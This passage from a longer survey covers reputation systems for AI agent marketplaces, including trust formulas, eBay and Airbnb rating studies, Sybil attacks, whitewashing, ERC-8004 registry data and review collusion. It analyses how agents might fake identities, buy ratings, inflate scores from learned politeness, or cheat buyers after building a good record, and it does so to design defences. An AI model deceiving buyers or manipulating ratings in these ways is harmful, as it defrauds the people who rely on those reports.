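EigenTrust's values are shares of a fixed total, not probabilities. B's 0.40 is the highest of the three, but a buyer can't compare it with the 71% needed for the prepaid job. In a network of a thousand equally honest peers, each would have about 0.001. EigenTrust also treats negative scores as zero, which erases Marsh's distinction between a stranger and a known cheat.

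### Tests in simulated markets

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 reporters and 101 sellers, whose delivery rates ran from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. Some reporters were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied by reporting an estimate of 80% as 20%. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a later version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average, and with a buyer that guessed 50% for every seller.

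When some reporters lied, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the beta system's, and it shrank as buyers gained experience of the reporters. When all of them lied, both models did worse than guessing 50%, though TRAVOS was misled less. The beta system had a small advantage when every reporter was noisy and the buyer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. When half the reporters lied and buyers had only ten past dealings with each, buyers that used reports were for a time less accurate than buyers that relied on direct experience alone. This effect disappeared after 20 dealings.

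In the mid-2000s, researchers built the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a contest for agents written by different teams. The agents play art appraisers who know some periods well and others badly. They can buy opinions from rivals, along with information about how reliable other rivals are. Accurate appraisers attract more clients, and the agent that earns the most money wins. This is a tougher test because other teams write the opponents, but an agent may win through its pricing or bargaining rather than its trust model.

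Success in a simulation shows that a model works against the kinds of behaviour its designers simulated. The sellers in the TRAVOS tests had fixed delivery rates and the liars followed a single rule, whereas a real liar could study the model and adapt. The simulated buyers also always knew whether a job had succeeded, which is often unclear with a research report or a piece of software. Average error is also a poor guide to money lost. For the prepaid job, a ten-point error costs nothing if it makes a 95% seller look like an 85% one, but it leads to a bad purchase if it makes a 65% seller look like a 75% one.

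### Newcomers, new tasks and new models

The beta formula gives a newcomer an estimated delivery rate of 0.5. At that rate the prepaid job has an expected loss of 30, so no buyer hires the newcomer and it never acquires a record. The 0.5 comes from assuming, without evidence about newcomers, that all delivery rates are equally likely. If past newcomers in a market delivered nine times out of ten, a buyer should start from 0.9. Marsh's basic trust similarly bases an agent's attitude to a stranger on its experience with everyone else. But where cheats can easily take new names, many newcomers will be returning cheats, which will lower the average delivery rate for newcomers.

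A buyer might accept the loss of 30 to learn about a newcomer. If all rates are equally likely, two newcomers in seven are good enough to hire. Even a buyer that learned a newcomer's exact rate from one job would gain only 5.7 a round on average after that, so it would need six more rounds to recover its 30. Its rivals could read its report for free. A small trial job is cheaper, but it gives little sign of what the seller will do when there is more money to take.

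A seller's record on one kind of task may not predict how it will do on another. Suppose a seller has delivered all 12 translations it was hired for but failed at both of its data analyses. Its combined record gives an estimate of 0.81, but its data analyses alone give 0.25. Marsh would count only similar situations, which is sensible, but someone must decide which situations are similar. Categories that are too broad let the translations hide the failures, while narrowing them too far leaves almost every seller without a relevant record.

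A buyer also has to decide how much of a seller's record to count after the seller changes its model. Sun and colleagues argue that evidence of an agent's ability should apply only to the agent's complete current configuration, and for a stated period. Ordinary forgetting does not achieve this, because it discounts old outcomes only as new ones arrive. A buyer that learns of the change could discount the old record at once. If a seller had delivered 80 times and failed 20, counting each old outcome as a tenth would give an estimate of 0.75, and counting it as a twentieth would lower the estimate to the buyer's break-even point. The right fraction depends on how similar the old and new models are, which the buyer cannot learn from the record.

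Trust scores for agents also appear in internet drafts, which are working documents, not standards, that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes a signed score from 0 to 1, with newcomers between 0.40 and 0.60. Issuers choose their own formulas, much as credit bureaus use private ones, and whoever uses the score decides what most values mean. A buyer therefore cannot read 0.75 as a 75% chance of delivery. Hood also recommends that a score used for a purchase be calculated no more than 30 seconds beforehand, but even a score that recent may rest entirely on work by a model the seller no longer runs.

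## Reputation as an incentive: evidence from online marketplaces

A trust score helps a buyer predict what a seller will do, and it may also change what the seller does if the seller knows buyers will see it. Chrysanthos Dellarocas, a researcher on online markets, calls these roles signalling and sanctioning. A rating works as a signal if buyers can infer the seller's type from it, such as whether the seller is skilled. It works as a sanction if a seller that could profit from cheating delivers anyway because a bad rating would reduce its future sales.

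Successful sanctioning can make a record less informative. Suppose a buyer has two prepaid jobs to offer, and will offer the second only if the first goes well. An opportunist can cheat on the first job and earn 100, or deliver it for 40 and cheat on the second for 100. If it values later earnings at a fraction *d* of immediate ones, waiting is worth at least as much when 40 + 100*d* ≥ 100, or *d* ≥ 0.6. An opportunist that patient builds the same clean record as an honest seller. The threat of losing the second job has gained the buyer one good delivery, but the record does not help it predict whether the seller will deliver again, so it should pay for the second job only if at least 71% of sellers were honest to begin with.

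### Why theory expects reputations to fade

In 2004 the economists Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied long-run dealings in which buyers observe a seller's conduct imperfectly. They proved that the seller cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interest if buyers knew its true type.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of delivered jobs get a bad report by accident, while 90% of undelivered jobs get one. Buyers believe that the seller is either honest or a cheat that never delivers. If they are 80% sure that it is honest, one bad report cuts their confidence to 31% and they stop hiring it. If they are 99% sure, the same report cuts their confidence only to 92%. They keep hiring the seller, and one good report brings their confidence back to 99%. A seller with an excellent reputation can therefore cheat occasionally without losing customers.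 But if it cheats regularly, it will get more bad reports than accidents can explain, and buyers will eventually realize that it is cheating.

Honest trade can still continue. In the repeated prepaid job with *d* above 0.6, even a known opportunist delivers, provided the buyer can reliably tell when it has cheated. The seller does gradually lose the extra trust it has because it might be the honest type, though the theorem does not specify how long that takes. Anything that renews buyers' doubts, such as a change of owner, gives the seller a reason to prove itself again.

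### What a good record earns on eBay

eBay, the auction site founded in 1995, gave economists a place to measure these effects. Buyers usually paid before the seller shipped anything, as in the prepaid job, and afterwards each side could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. Early studies compared the prices that sellers with different ratings obtained. Most found that better-rated sellers earned more, but experienced sellers also write better listings and answer questions faster, so the ratings may not have been the cause.

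*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomised experiment that avoided this problem. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net feedback score above 2,000, with a single negative. He put together matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities. Over 198 pairs, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones 56%, and buyers were willing to pay the established identity 8.1% more.

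The result is barely significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.044, one-sided). Some or all of the premium may also have come from buyers' own experience with Swanson. Known former customers made up 24% of the bidders on lots sold under his established identity, counting each bidder once per lot, compared with 11% on the other lots.

It is unclear whether such a premium is large enough to keep a seller honest. In the prepaid job, it would let an established seller charge 108.1 where a newcomer charges 100. If a seller that cheated could start again as a newcomer, it would gain 60 by cheating and lose 8.1 in each later round. Honesty would then be at least as profitable as cheating only if 8.1*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 60, or *d* ≥ 0.88. Even a seller that did not discount future income would have to expect more than eight jobs in all for honesty to be more profitable.

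In a smaller experiment with 35 pairs, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative comments on each identity. The comments had no detectable effect on sales. The identities with negative comments sold 14 lots and those without sold 16. Resnick and colleagues suspect that buyers looked only at the net score in the listing and never clicked through to the comments.

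Another explanation is that the negative ratings justified only a small discount. On one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales if they had no earlier blemish, and on 2.5% if they had one. The risk more than triples, but even a buyer who stood to lose the whole price should cut their bid by only about 2%, and 35 pairs are far too few to detect a difference that small.

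*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed individual sellers over time and found a much stronger response. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% before its first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. The next negatives arrived 25% faster than the first but did much less harm to sales. In a model from an earlier version of the paper (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2004), they arrive faster because a seller whose reputation has already suffered has less to protect and so makes less effort. But a bad batch of stock could also cause several complaints in a row without any change in effort.

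Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. The sanctioning account predicts this increase, because a seller who has decided to quit has no future sales to protect. But some sellers may have quit because of the complaints.

Buyers could infer less from eBay's seller ratings than they might have assumed. Ginger Jin and Andrew Kato bought baseball cards on the site and had professional graders examine them. Well-rated sellers were less likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all, but among the genuine cards that arrived, those from better-rated sellers were not of higher quality.

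Ratings can also partly replace long relationships between buyers and sellers. Eachnet, a Chinese auction site, introduced ratings in 2001, after two years without them. Hongbin Cai and colleagues found that sellers with successful histories depended more on repeat buyers before the change and sold more products in more regions afterwards.

### What silence conceals

Public complaints on eBay are rare. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites figures that Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis published in 2015, in which the median seller had 100% positive ratings and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. A seller with 98% is therefore in the bottom tenth, though a buyer might think that score excellent. In eBay's internal records, Nosko and Tadelis found three times as many complaints to customer service as negative ratings, so evidently many unhappy buyers did not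 complain in public.

Suppose 70% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating, but only 10% of dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one. The table shows the results for two sellers after 100 sales each.

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied buyers | 90 | 60 |
| Positive ratings | 63 | 42 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 4 |
| Positives as a share of ratings | 98% | 91% |
| Positives as a share of sales | 63% | 42% |

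If satisfaction means delivery, a buyer who hired Seller B for the prepaid job would lose 16 on average, despite the seller's displayed score of 91%. Buyers also learn about sellers more slowly when some customers leave no rating. After 25 sales, Seller B still has a 36% chance of having no negative ratings. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) point out in *Learning from Online Ratings* that the number of sales buyers need before ratings reveal a seller's type also affects the cost of entering the market.

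Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing positive ratings by all sales, as in the table's last row, so that a sale without a rating counts against the seller. On this measure eBay's sellers averaged 64%, with far more variation between them. In a randomised trial, eBay used the measure to rank search results for some buyers. Those buyers were more likely to buy on the site again, which suggests that they had dealt with better sellers.

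eBay did not display the measure, and Nosko and Tadelis advised against doing so, because sellers who knew that silence hurt them would pester silent buyers for praise. Secrecy keeps the signal accurate but gives up much of the sanction, since a seller has little reason to work for a score it does not know exists.

### Retaliation

Until 2008, eBay sellers could answer a negative rating with one of their own. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found that when both sides left negative ratings, the seller usually rated on the same day as the buyer or the day after. This pattern was weaker for positive ratings. Buyers who wanted to protect their own scores therefore had good reason to withhold negative ratings.

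eBay responded by taking away sellers' right to leave anything but positive ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl tracked about 15,000 users across the change and found that buyers' anonymous ratings of sellers improved, while sellers left the site no faster than before. This suggests that existing sellers tried harder, which would be sanctioning at work, although some bad sellers may have stayed and simply sold less.

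One-sided rating suits a market in which the buyer can do little harm after paying. On Airbnb, a guest can wreck the host's home, so hosts need ratings of guests too. To prevent each side from reacting to the other's review in its own, Airbnb adopted simultaneous disclosure, which keeps both reviews hidden until both sides have written one or the time for reviewing has run out. Luca notes in *Designing Online Marketplaces* that buyers may still withhold criticism if they think a harsh review would make other sellers reluctant to deal with them.

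The benefits were smaller than one might expect. Fradkin reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that simultaneous disclosure made reviews less reciprocal and more frequent in an experiment on Airbnb, but he and his co-authors could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. According to Filippas and colleagues, simultaneous disclosure reduced the percentage of five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

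Airbnb also offered guests a $25 coupon to review listings that had no reviews, and Fradkin and David Holtz followed the listings for a year. The coupons produced more reviews, and more negative ones, but the listings gained no extra bookings, and the match between guests and homes became slightly worse by the researchers' measures. The increase in critical reviews was therefore not evidence that the coupons had worked. The researchers' explanation for these results is that the paid reviews reflected quality less closely than the voluntary ones did.

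### Rating inflation

In the online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Workers may have improved, or employers may have lowered their standards. To separate these causes, the researchers compared the stars with the written comments, using the relationship between the two in the market's early years as a baseline. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. By the researchers' estimate, lower standards explain more than half of the overall rise.

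For some months the platform also asked employers whether they would hire the same worker again, and promised to keep the answer private. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the worker four stars or more. The private scores fell over this period, while the public scores for the same jobs rose.

After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private scores in batches, so workers generally could not tell which employer had given which score. The scores immediately began to rise, though the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Because workers could not easily identify a critic, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers inflated the scores out of reluctance to harm workers' prospects. In an earlier version of the paper (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019), they also allowed that employers might fear workers would trace the score to them, and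 batching may not have removed that fear entirely.

Either motive can start a spiral. When most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does more damage than it used to, so employers become less willing to give one. Four-star ratings then become rarer and even more damaging. The harm from a bad rating gives workers a reason to avoid one, but it also makes employers unwilling to report honestly.

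A mark of quality loses value as more sellers obtain it. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that eBay UK's "top rated seller" badge raised demand more in categories where few other sellers held it. A platform can keep a badge scarce by tightening its criteria, but no one controls how generously thousands of employers give star ratings.

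### Platform guarantees

A platform can also protect buyers directly by refunding them when a seller fails to deliver. If it refunds the full 100 in a share *g* of such cases, the buyer in the prepaid job gains on average when 40*p* ≥ 100(1 − *g*)(1 − *p*). With *g* at 0.8, a seller needs a 33% chance of delivering to be worth hiring, compared with 71% without the guarantee.

The effect on the seller depends on who pays for the refunds. If the platform charges each refund to the seller, cheating earns 100(1 − *g*) on average, and delivering is at least as profitable as cheating, even in a single deal, when *g* is at least 0.6. If the platform pays out of its own funds, the seller is as tempted to cheat as before, and buyers have less reason to avoid that seller.

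In 2016, Xiang Hui and colleagues studied eBay's buyer guarantee. After it was introduced, the premium that buyers paid to sellers with eBay's badge shrank, as one would expect if buyers needed reputation less. Low-quality sellers also left at a higher rate, and the quality of those who stayed improved. The guarantee thus did some of what ratings had done, but it made everyone rely on the platform to judge disputes.

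### When software does the rating

People gave many of these ratings out of courtesy. A rating mostly helps other buyers, so a selfish buyer would not leave one, yet Resnick and colleagues cite a finding that half of eBay's buyers did, and compare it to saying thank you. An agent can report on every job with almost no effort, but if it serves only its principal's profit, it has no reason to help rival buyers. A market of agents may therefore have to require reports, perhaps as a condition of reading other agents' reports. The disappointing results of Airbnb's coupons are still a warning about opinions on quality, but they apply less to facts that software can log, such as whether a file arrived by the deadline.

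Even without anger, a seller's agent could answer every negative rating with one of its own because doing so deters criticism. Disclosing both ratings simultaneously would block this, as it does between people. Luca's concern about harsh reviewers becomes more serious with agents, because software can check a buyer's entire rating history before accepting a job and turn away strict raters. Hiding who gave which rating would prevent that, but it would also prevent buyers from weighting each report by the reporter's past accuracy, as TRAVOS does.

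Rating inflation depended more on human feeling. An agent that rates work by whether it passes an agreed set of tests will not raise its rating to spare the worker. An agent built on a language model might, if it has learned human politeness from its training text, and any agent might inflate its ratings if sellers refuse to deal with strict raters.

Agents can read every comment on a seller's record, which the eBay buyers apparently did not. This makes sanctions stronger but more abrupt. When an eBay seller received its first negative rating, its sales declined over the following weeks. But if all buyers of the prepaid job use the beta formula, a seller with four deliveries and one failure is exactly at their break-even point, and it loses every customer at once if it gets one more bad report, true or false. It then cannot earn the good reports that would restore its score. In Cabral and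 Hortaçsu's model, sellers with bad records tend to leave the market and may come back under a new identity. An agent that has lost all its customers has an even stronger reason to do the same.

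## Identity: Sybil attacks and the cost of a new name

A bad rating only hurts a seller that keeps its name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call it whitewashing when a user with a poor reputation starts afresh under a new name. They list it separately from the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many at once, for instance to write its own reviews. Both rely on new names being easy to get.

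### Identifiers, parties and principals

An identifier is a label, such as an account name or a public key, that stays the same across transactions. A digital signature can show a buyer that the same key holder has returned, but not how many other keys that holder has. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) therefore distinguishes entities from the identities they present, which are all that others on a network can see. A buyer that wants three independent opinions of a seller needs to know that the three identifiers giving them belong to different parties.

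Being distinct and being accountable are separate properties. A party is accountable if someone can make it or its principal answer for what it does. A company's fifty brands are all accountable but are not distinct parties, while a trader limited to one pseudonymous account is distinct but beyond a court's reach. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's "protocol identity", its persistent label on a blockchain, and its "economic identity". Ford and Strauss argue that online misconduct usually goes unpunished because users can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous.

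### Douceur's argument

Douceur asked whether strangers on a network can prove that they are distinct without an authority to vouch for them. He favoured the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can break the cryptography. Without an authority, a participant can only test the others itself or take the word of those it has already accepted.

Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A test must therefore measure a limited resource, such as computing power. For example, the tester can send each identity a different random number and require it to quickly find data that, when hashed with that number, produces a result ending in a set number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single hash.

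Testing identities with computational puzzles has two weaknesses. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve, so a party with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. The tester also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle for any number of identities in turn.

Vouching makes matters worse. Suppose participants accept any identity that 100 accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who control 100 identities can then admit as many more as they like. If 10,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, even one weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of 100 and end up with 100 identities, each with enough participants to vouch for it.

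Douceur concludes that, without an authority, a network can keep Sybils out only if participants have nearly equal resources, test all identities simultaneously, and require more participants to vouch for an identity than there are bad participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks. They are especially unrealistic for agents, because a principal can rent a data centre by the hour. The argument does not rule out limiting the number of Sybils, and it does not show that an authority will do its job well. Douceur also warns that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the body that allocates those addresses.

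### Scores that Sybils cannot raise

A market that cannot keep Sybils out might still use a reputation formula that they cannot exploit, but Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no such formula is symmetric. As Traupman explains, a formula is symmetric if reputations depend only on the pattern of ratings, so relabelling the participants does not change them.

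A symmetric reputation formula, meaning one that ignores names, can be exploited by copying the whole market. Suppose a mediocre seller creates one Sybil for every participant and has the Sybils rate one another exactly as the originals do. The market now has two identical halves, and the formula gives matching participants the same score, so the Sybil in the best seller's position ties with the best seller. The only symmetric formulas that resist this attack give everyone the same score.

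An asymmetric formula treats some participants as special, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted peers. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric formulas based on flows are Sybil-proof. These formulas measure how much trust can flow from the buyer to a seller through a network of links with limited capacity. If the buyer trusts A up to 5 and A trusts a seller up to 3, the seller scores 3. If the seller then creates 100 Sybils that praise one another, any trust that reaches them must still pass through A's link, so none of them can score more than 3.

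However, each of the 100 Sybils can score 3, so a buyer that risks 3 on each could lose 300 unless it caps the total it risks on sellers reached through the same link. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another. Flow-based scores also differ from buyer to buyer, and an honest stranger with no links to the buyer scores zero.

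### What a new name must cost

Even a Sybil-proof formula does not stop whitewashing. In the prepaid job, a seller gains 60 by cheating instead of delivering. If buyers treat newcomers like anyone else, a new name must cost at least 60 to make cheating unprofitable. If the seller can wait until the next round to buy the name and *d* is 0.9, the price must be at least 66.7.

Names can be free if newcomers earn nothing for long enough. With *d* at 0.9, a cheat that starts again loses earnings worth 36 in the first round and 32.4 in the second. One round without earnings is too little to deter it, but two are enough, because the total loss of 68.4 exceeds the 60 gained by cheating.

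Buyers must pay these newcomers only on delivery, even at a price of 60 that just covers their costs. If paid in advance, a cheat could take the 60, change its name and do the same again, making more each round than the 40 an established seller earns honestly. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a similar custom among people who traded playing cards online, where the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

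Under this arrangement, each honest newcomer gives up 40 in its first round and 36, after discounting, in its second. Buyers benefit because they get work worth 140 for 60. If buyers instead refuse to deal with newcomers for two rounds, nobody benefits, and each missed job loses 80 of joint profit.

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a better convention could spare honest newcomers. In their model, a large population meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Some players leave each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

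Under one convention, everybody trusts newcomers until somebody defects, and then everybody defects forever. The threat deters cheating, but a single mistake ends all cooperation, and in a large population somebody soon makes one. Under a more robust convention, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, these dues reduce the population's total payoff to about 5% below that of full cooperation.

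Friedman and Resnick proved that no convention can do significantly better than one that transfers value from newcomers to established players, when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be enough better off than newcomers that none of them wants to cheat and start again under a new name. The transfer creates that difference without destroying value, as any other way would.

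An entry fee can replace these dues, but a single fee is hard to set for both rich and poor players. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Deterring a rich player from cheating would take a fee of about 111, but a poor player would gain at most 10 from joining.

### Defences compared

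| Defence | What limits the number of names | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Money | Newcomers, especially poor ones | A rich cheat treats the fee as an expense |
| Proof of work | Computing power | Everyone who joins | Attackers may have far more computing power |
| Stake | Money on deposit | Sellers with little capital | Someone must establish the fault |
| Social graph | Links to real people | Newcomers without connections | Real people accept links from Sybils |
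| Certified identity | Official documents | People who lose privacy or lack papers | Issuers make mistakes; cheats register new companies |
| Personhood credential | One credential per person | People who cannot enrol | Holders sell or lend their credentials |
| Agent credential | A link to the principal | Principals, who become answerable | The principal may be out of reach or penniless |

In blockchains that use proof of work or proof of stake, a participant's chance of adding the next block depends on its computing power or deposit, so splitting one account into a thousand brings no advantage. A reputation system could weight reviewers in the same way, but the richest reviewers would then have the most influence over ratings.

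*SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) points out that Sybils can behave well until they attack, so past conduct is not enough to expose them. It looks instead at who is connected to whom. It assumes that an attacker can create any number of names but can persuade few real people to befriend them, so only a few links connect the Sybils to everyone else. A member accepts a stranger if random paths starting from each of them cross, but few paths that start among the Sybils reach the rest of the network.

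Some defenses use social networks to detect Sybils, assuming that fake accounts have few links to honest users. Bimal Viswanath and colleagues showed in 2010 that these methods in effect look for tightly knit communities around a trusted member, so they also reject honest people in other communities. In 2011 Zhi Yang and colleagues found that Sybil accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, linked mostly to ordinary users instead of to one another. Agents have no friendships of their own, and a graph of their past trades would be a poor substitute because Sybils can trade among themselves.

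Certified identity gives the market the kind of authority Douceur's argument calls for, but users may lose their privacy. Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise, once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, in which an intermediary gives each person only one identifier per market without learning which one. They compare the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a new public key inside, and the intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the key, which the applicant can then use under a pseudonym. Applicants should wait before using the key, or the intermediary could guess from the timing whose it is.

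In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed similar "personhood credentials" for telling people from AI systems online. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which lets them prove to websites that they are human without revealing who they are. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites cannot combine their records of the same person. Ford and Strauss proposed that people collect their pseudonyms in person at "pseudonym parties". If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's demand for simultaneous tests.

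A personhood credential limits how many names a person has, but it does not show who is responsible for an agent. To show this, Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents carry signed tokens that identify the agent and its user and record what the user has authorised. An injured buyer then has someone to pursue, but the user loses their anonymity.

One person can legitimately run a thousand agents under either kind of credential. If the agents openly share one principal and one record, they resemble the branches of a chain store, and a buyer cheated by one can warn others about all of them. They become a Sybil attack when they pose as separate parties in a process that counts each party separately, such as an average of ratings, a vote, or a search for independent opinions. A market can therefore allow any number of agents if it limits each principal's influence. To do so, it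 must know which agents share a principal, and a principal who owns several companies may still count as several.

### ERC-8004 in practice

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard that gives agents public registries. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and within days on two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token, which can point to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry stores each piece of feedback as a number with two free-text tags for what the number measures. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

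Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and feedback entry on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no working Validation Registry on any of them (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
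| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file. The study's abstract describes the services in the table as "live", but its count covers services that agents declared, so the share that work may be even lower. Mass registration is not always an attack. One account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

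The feedback is hard to use even when it is sincere, because reviewers choose their own scales. Under the tag "review", some rate out of 5 and others out of 100, while entries under "revenues" run into the thousands. The registry can report a plain average of these numbers, and it accepts positive or negative values as large as 10^38.

A single entry can therefore move an average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, they add up to *nm*. To make the mean equal *T* after one more rating, the total must become (*n* + 1)*T*, so the new rating must be

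(*n* + 1)*T* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would only force an attacker to send more of them. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 would need ten ratings of 100 to raise its mean to 90. Most agents have few ratings, so among agents scored out of 100, the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to reach 90.

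On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a false rating. This shows that false ratings are cheap, but not how profitable they would be, because an attacker's potential gain is not the same as an agent's past revenue.

The designers of ERC-8004 anticipated Sybil attacks, so anyone who asks the registry for an average score must name the reviewers to include. This makes the score asymmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense. But a buyer needs some way to choose those reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to rate reviewers do not yet exist.

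Reviewers need a blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. To flag Sybils, Xiong and colleagues found the account that first sent each reviewer this currency, then traced the payments back from funder to funder. They grouped reviewers whose funding began with the same account, on one blockchain or several, and excluded funders that were smart contracts.

Accounts funded from the same source may have different owners. Crypto exchanges often pay out withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so unless the researchers removed those accounts separately, unrelated customers of one exchange would look like a single group. The same would happen to users of a platform that gives them their first coins. The method can also miss Sybils, because a careful attacker can fund each one from a different source.

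The largest groups behaved like software, moving from agent to agent and repeating the same scores and tags. That is evidence of automation but not necessarily of deceit, since an honest monitoring service might do the same. Where agents also had other feedback, the flagged ratings typically raised their scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Reviewers paid to praise sellers would not cause that drop, but reviewers attacking competitors might.

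Independently of the flags, the study found that at least 98.7% of rating entries on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made a payment of the kind used by x402, a common payment protocol for agents. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, replacing the mean with a median or similar measure, and limiting influence per principal instead of per address. Without the per-principal limit, a median gives little protection, because an attacker can cheaply create enough addresses to supply more than half the ratings.

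### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

An agent may also earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it. Gatta and colleagues model an agent's reputation by how good its ratings are and how long a record supports them. Both increase the volume of business, *v*, that buyers entrust to the agent. Each round, the agent can work honestly for a fee or take a share of *v* and start again with a poor reputation.

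A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose by cheating, but it also lets the agent steal more today. Gatta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the second effect is stronger, so the agents with the best reputations are the most tempted to cheat.

In the prepaid job, whether a better reputation discourages cheating depends on the seller's patience. Suppose a seller's reputation brings it *v* jobs every round. Honest work is worth 40*v*/(1 − *d*), while cheating brings 100*v* at once plus the value of starting again, which does not depend on *v*. With *d* at 0.9, each extra job per round adds 400 to the value of honesty and 100 to the value of cheating. With *d* at 0.5, it adds only 80 to the value of honesty and still adds 100 to the value of cheating, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. The two increases are equal when *d* is 0.6, the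 same threshold as in the repeated job.

The temptation to cheat also depends on how much cheating damages the agent's record. If a long record survives one betrayal nearly intact, the agent loses less than if it has to start again under a new name. To deter cheating, a market must therefore make misconduct count heavily against the old name. In the model, buyers entrust business by a fixed rule and never suspect that a well-rated agent is about to cheat. More suspicious buyers would give such an agent less business, so it would have less to steal.

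Gatta and colleagues add a stake to the model, a deposit proportional to *v* that the agent forfeits if it cheats. For the prepaid job, a stake of 60 per job cancels the immediate gain from cheating. If tying up the money costs the seller 10% per round, honest work earns less and the necessary stake rises to about 67. A proportional stake grows with the amount the agent could steal, whereas a fixed price for a new name becomes trivial to an agent with enough business. But Gatta and colleagues warn that by making honest work less profitable, the stake can change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

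## Manipulated reputations: collusion, bought reviews and betrayal by well-rated sellers

Even if each principal in a market has only one name and can never drop it, cheats can still mislead buyers by manipulating reputations in at least four ways.

| Manipulation | What the cheat does | Are the reports false? |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A rater acting alone praises a seller that failed or slanders one that delivered | Yes |
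| Collusion | Raters and sellers agree on what to report, by trading praise or paying for it | Yes |
| Value imbalance | A seller delivers cheap jobs, then cheats on an expensive one | No |
| Cheating ahead of the ratings | A seller cheats when it is about to leave, or before earlier victims have reported | No |

Under the beta formula, two false reports of delivery are enough to get a newcomer hired for the prepaid job. A false report of failure has a larger effect, because it cancels 2.5 real deliveries. A seller with eight deliveries and no failures would lose all its customers after three such reports.

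Collusion lets sellers build long records without doing any work. If ten sellers each report one successful job from each of the others, all ten have nine deliveries and an estimated delivery rate of 91%. A filter that discards reports far from the average won't catch them, because their reports all agree.

### Cheating when more is at stake

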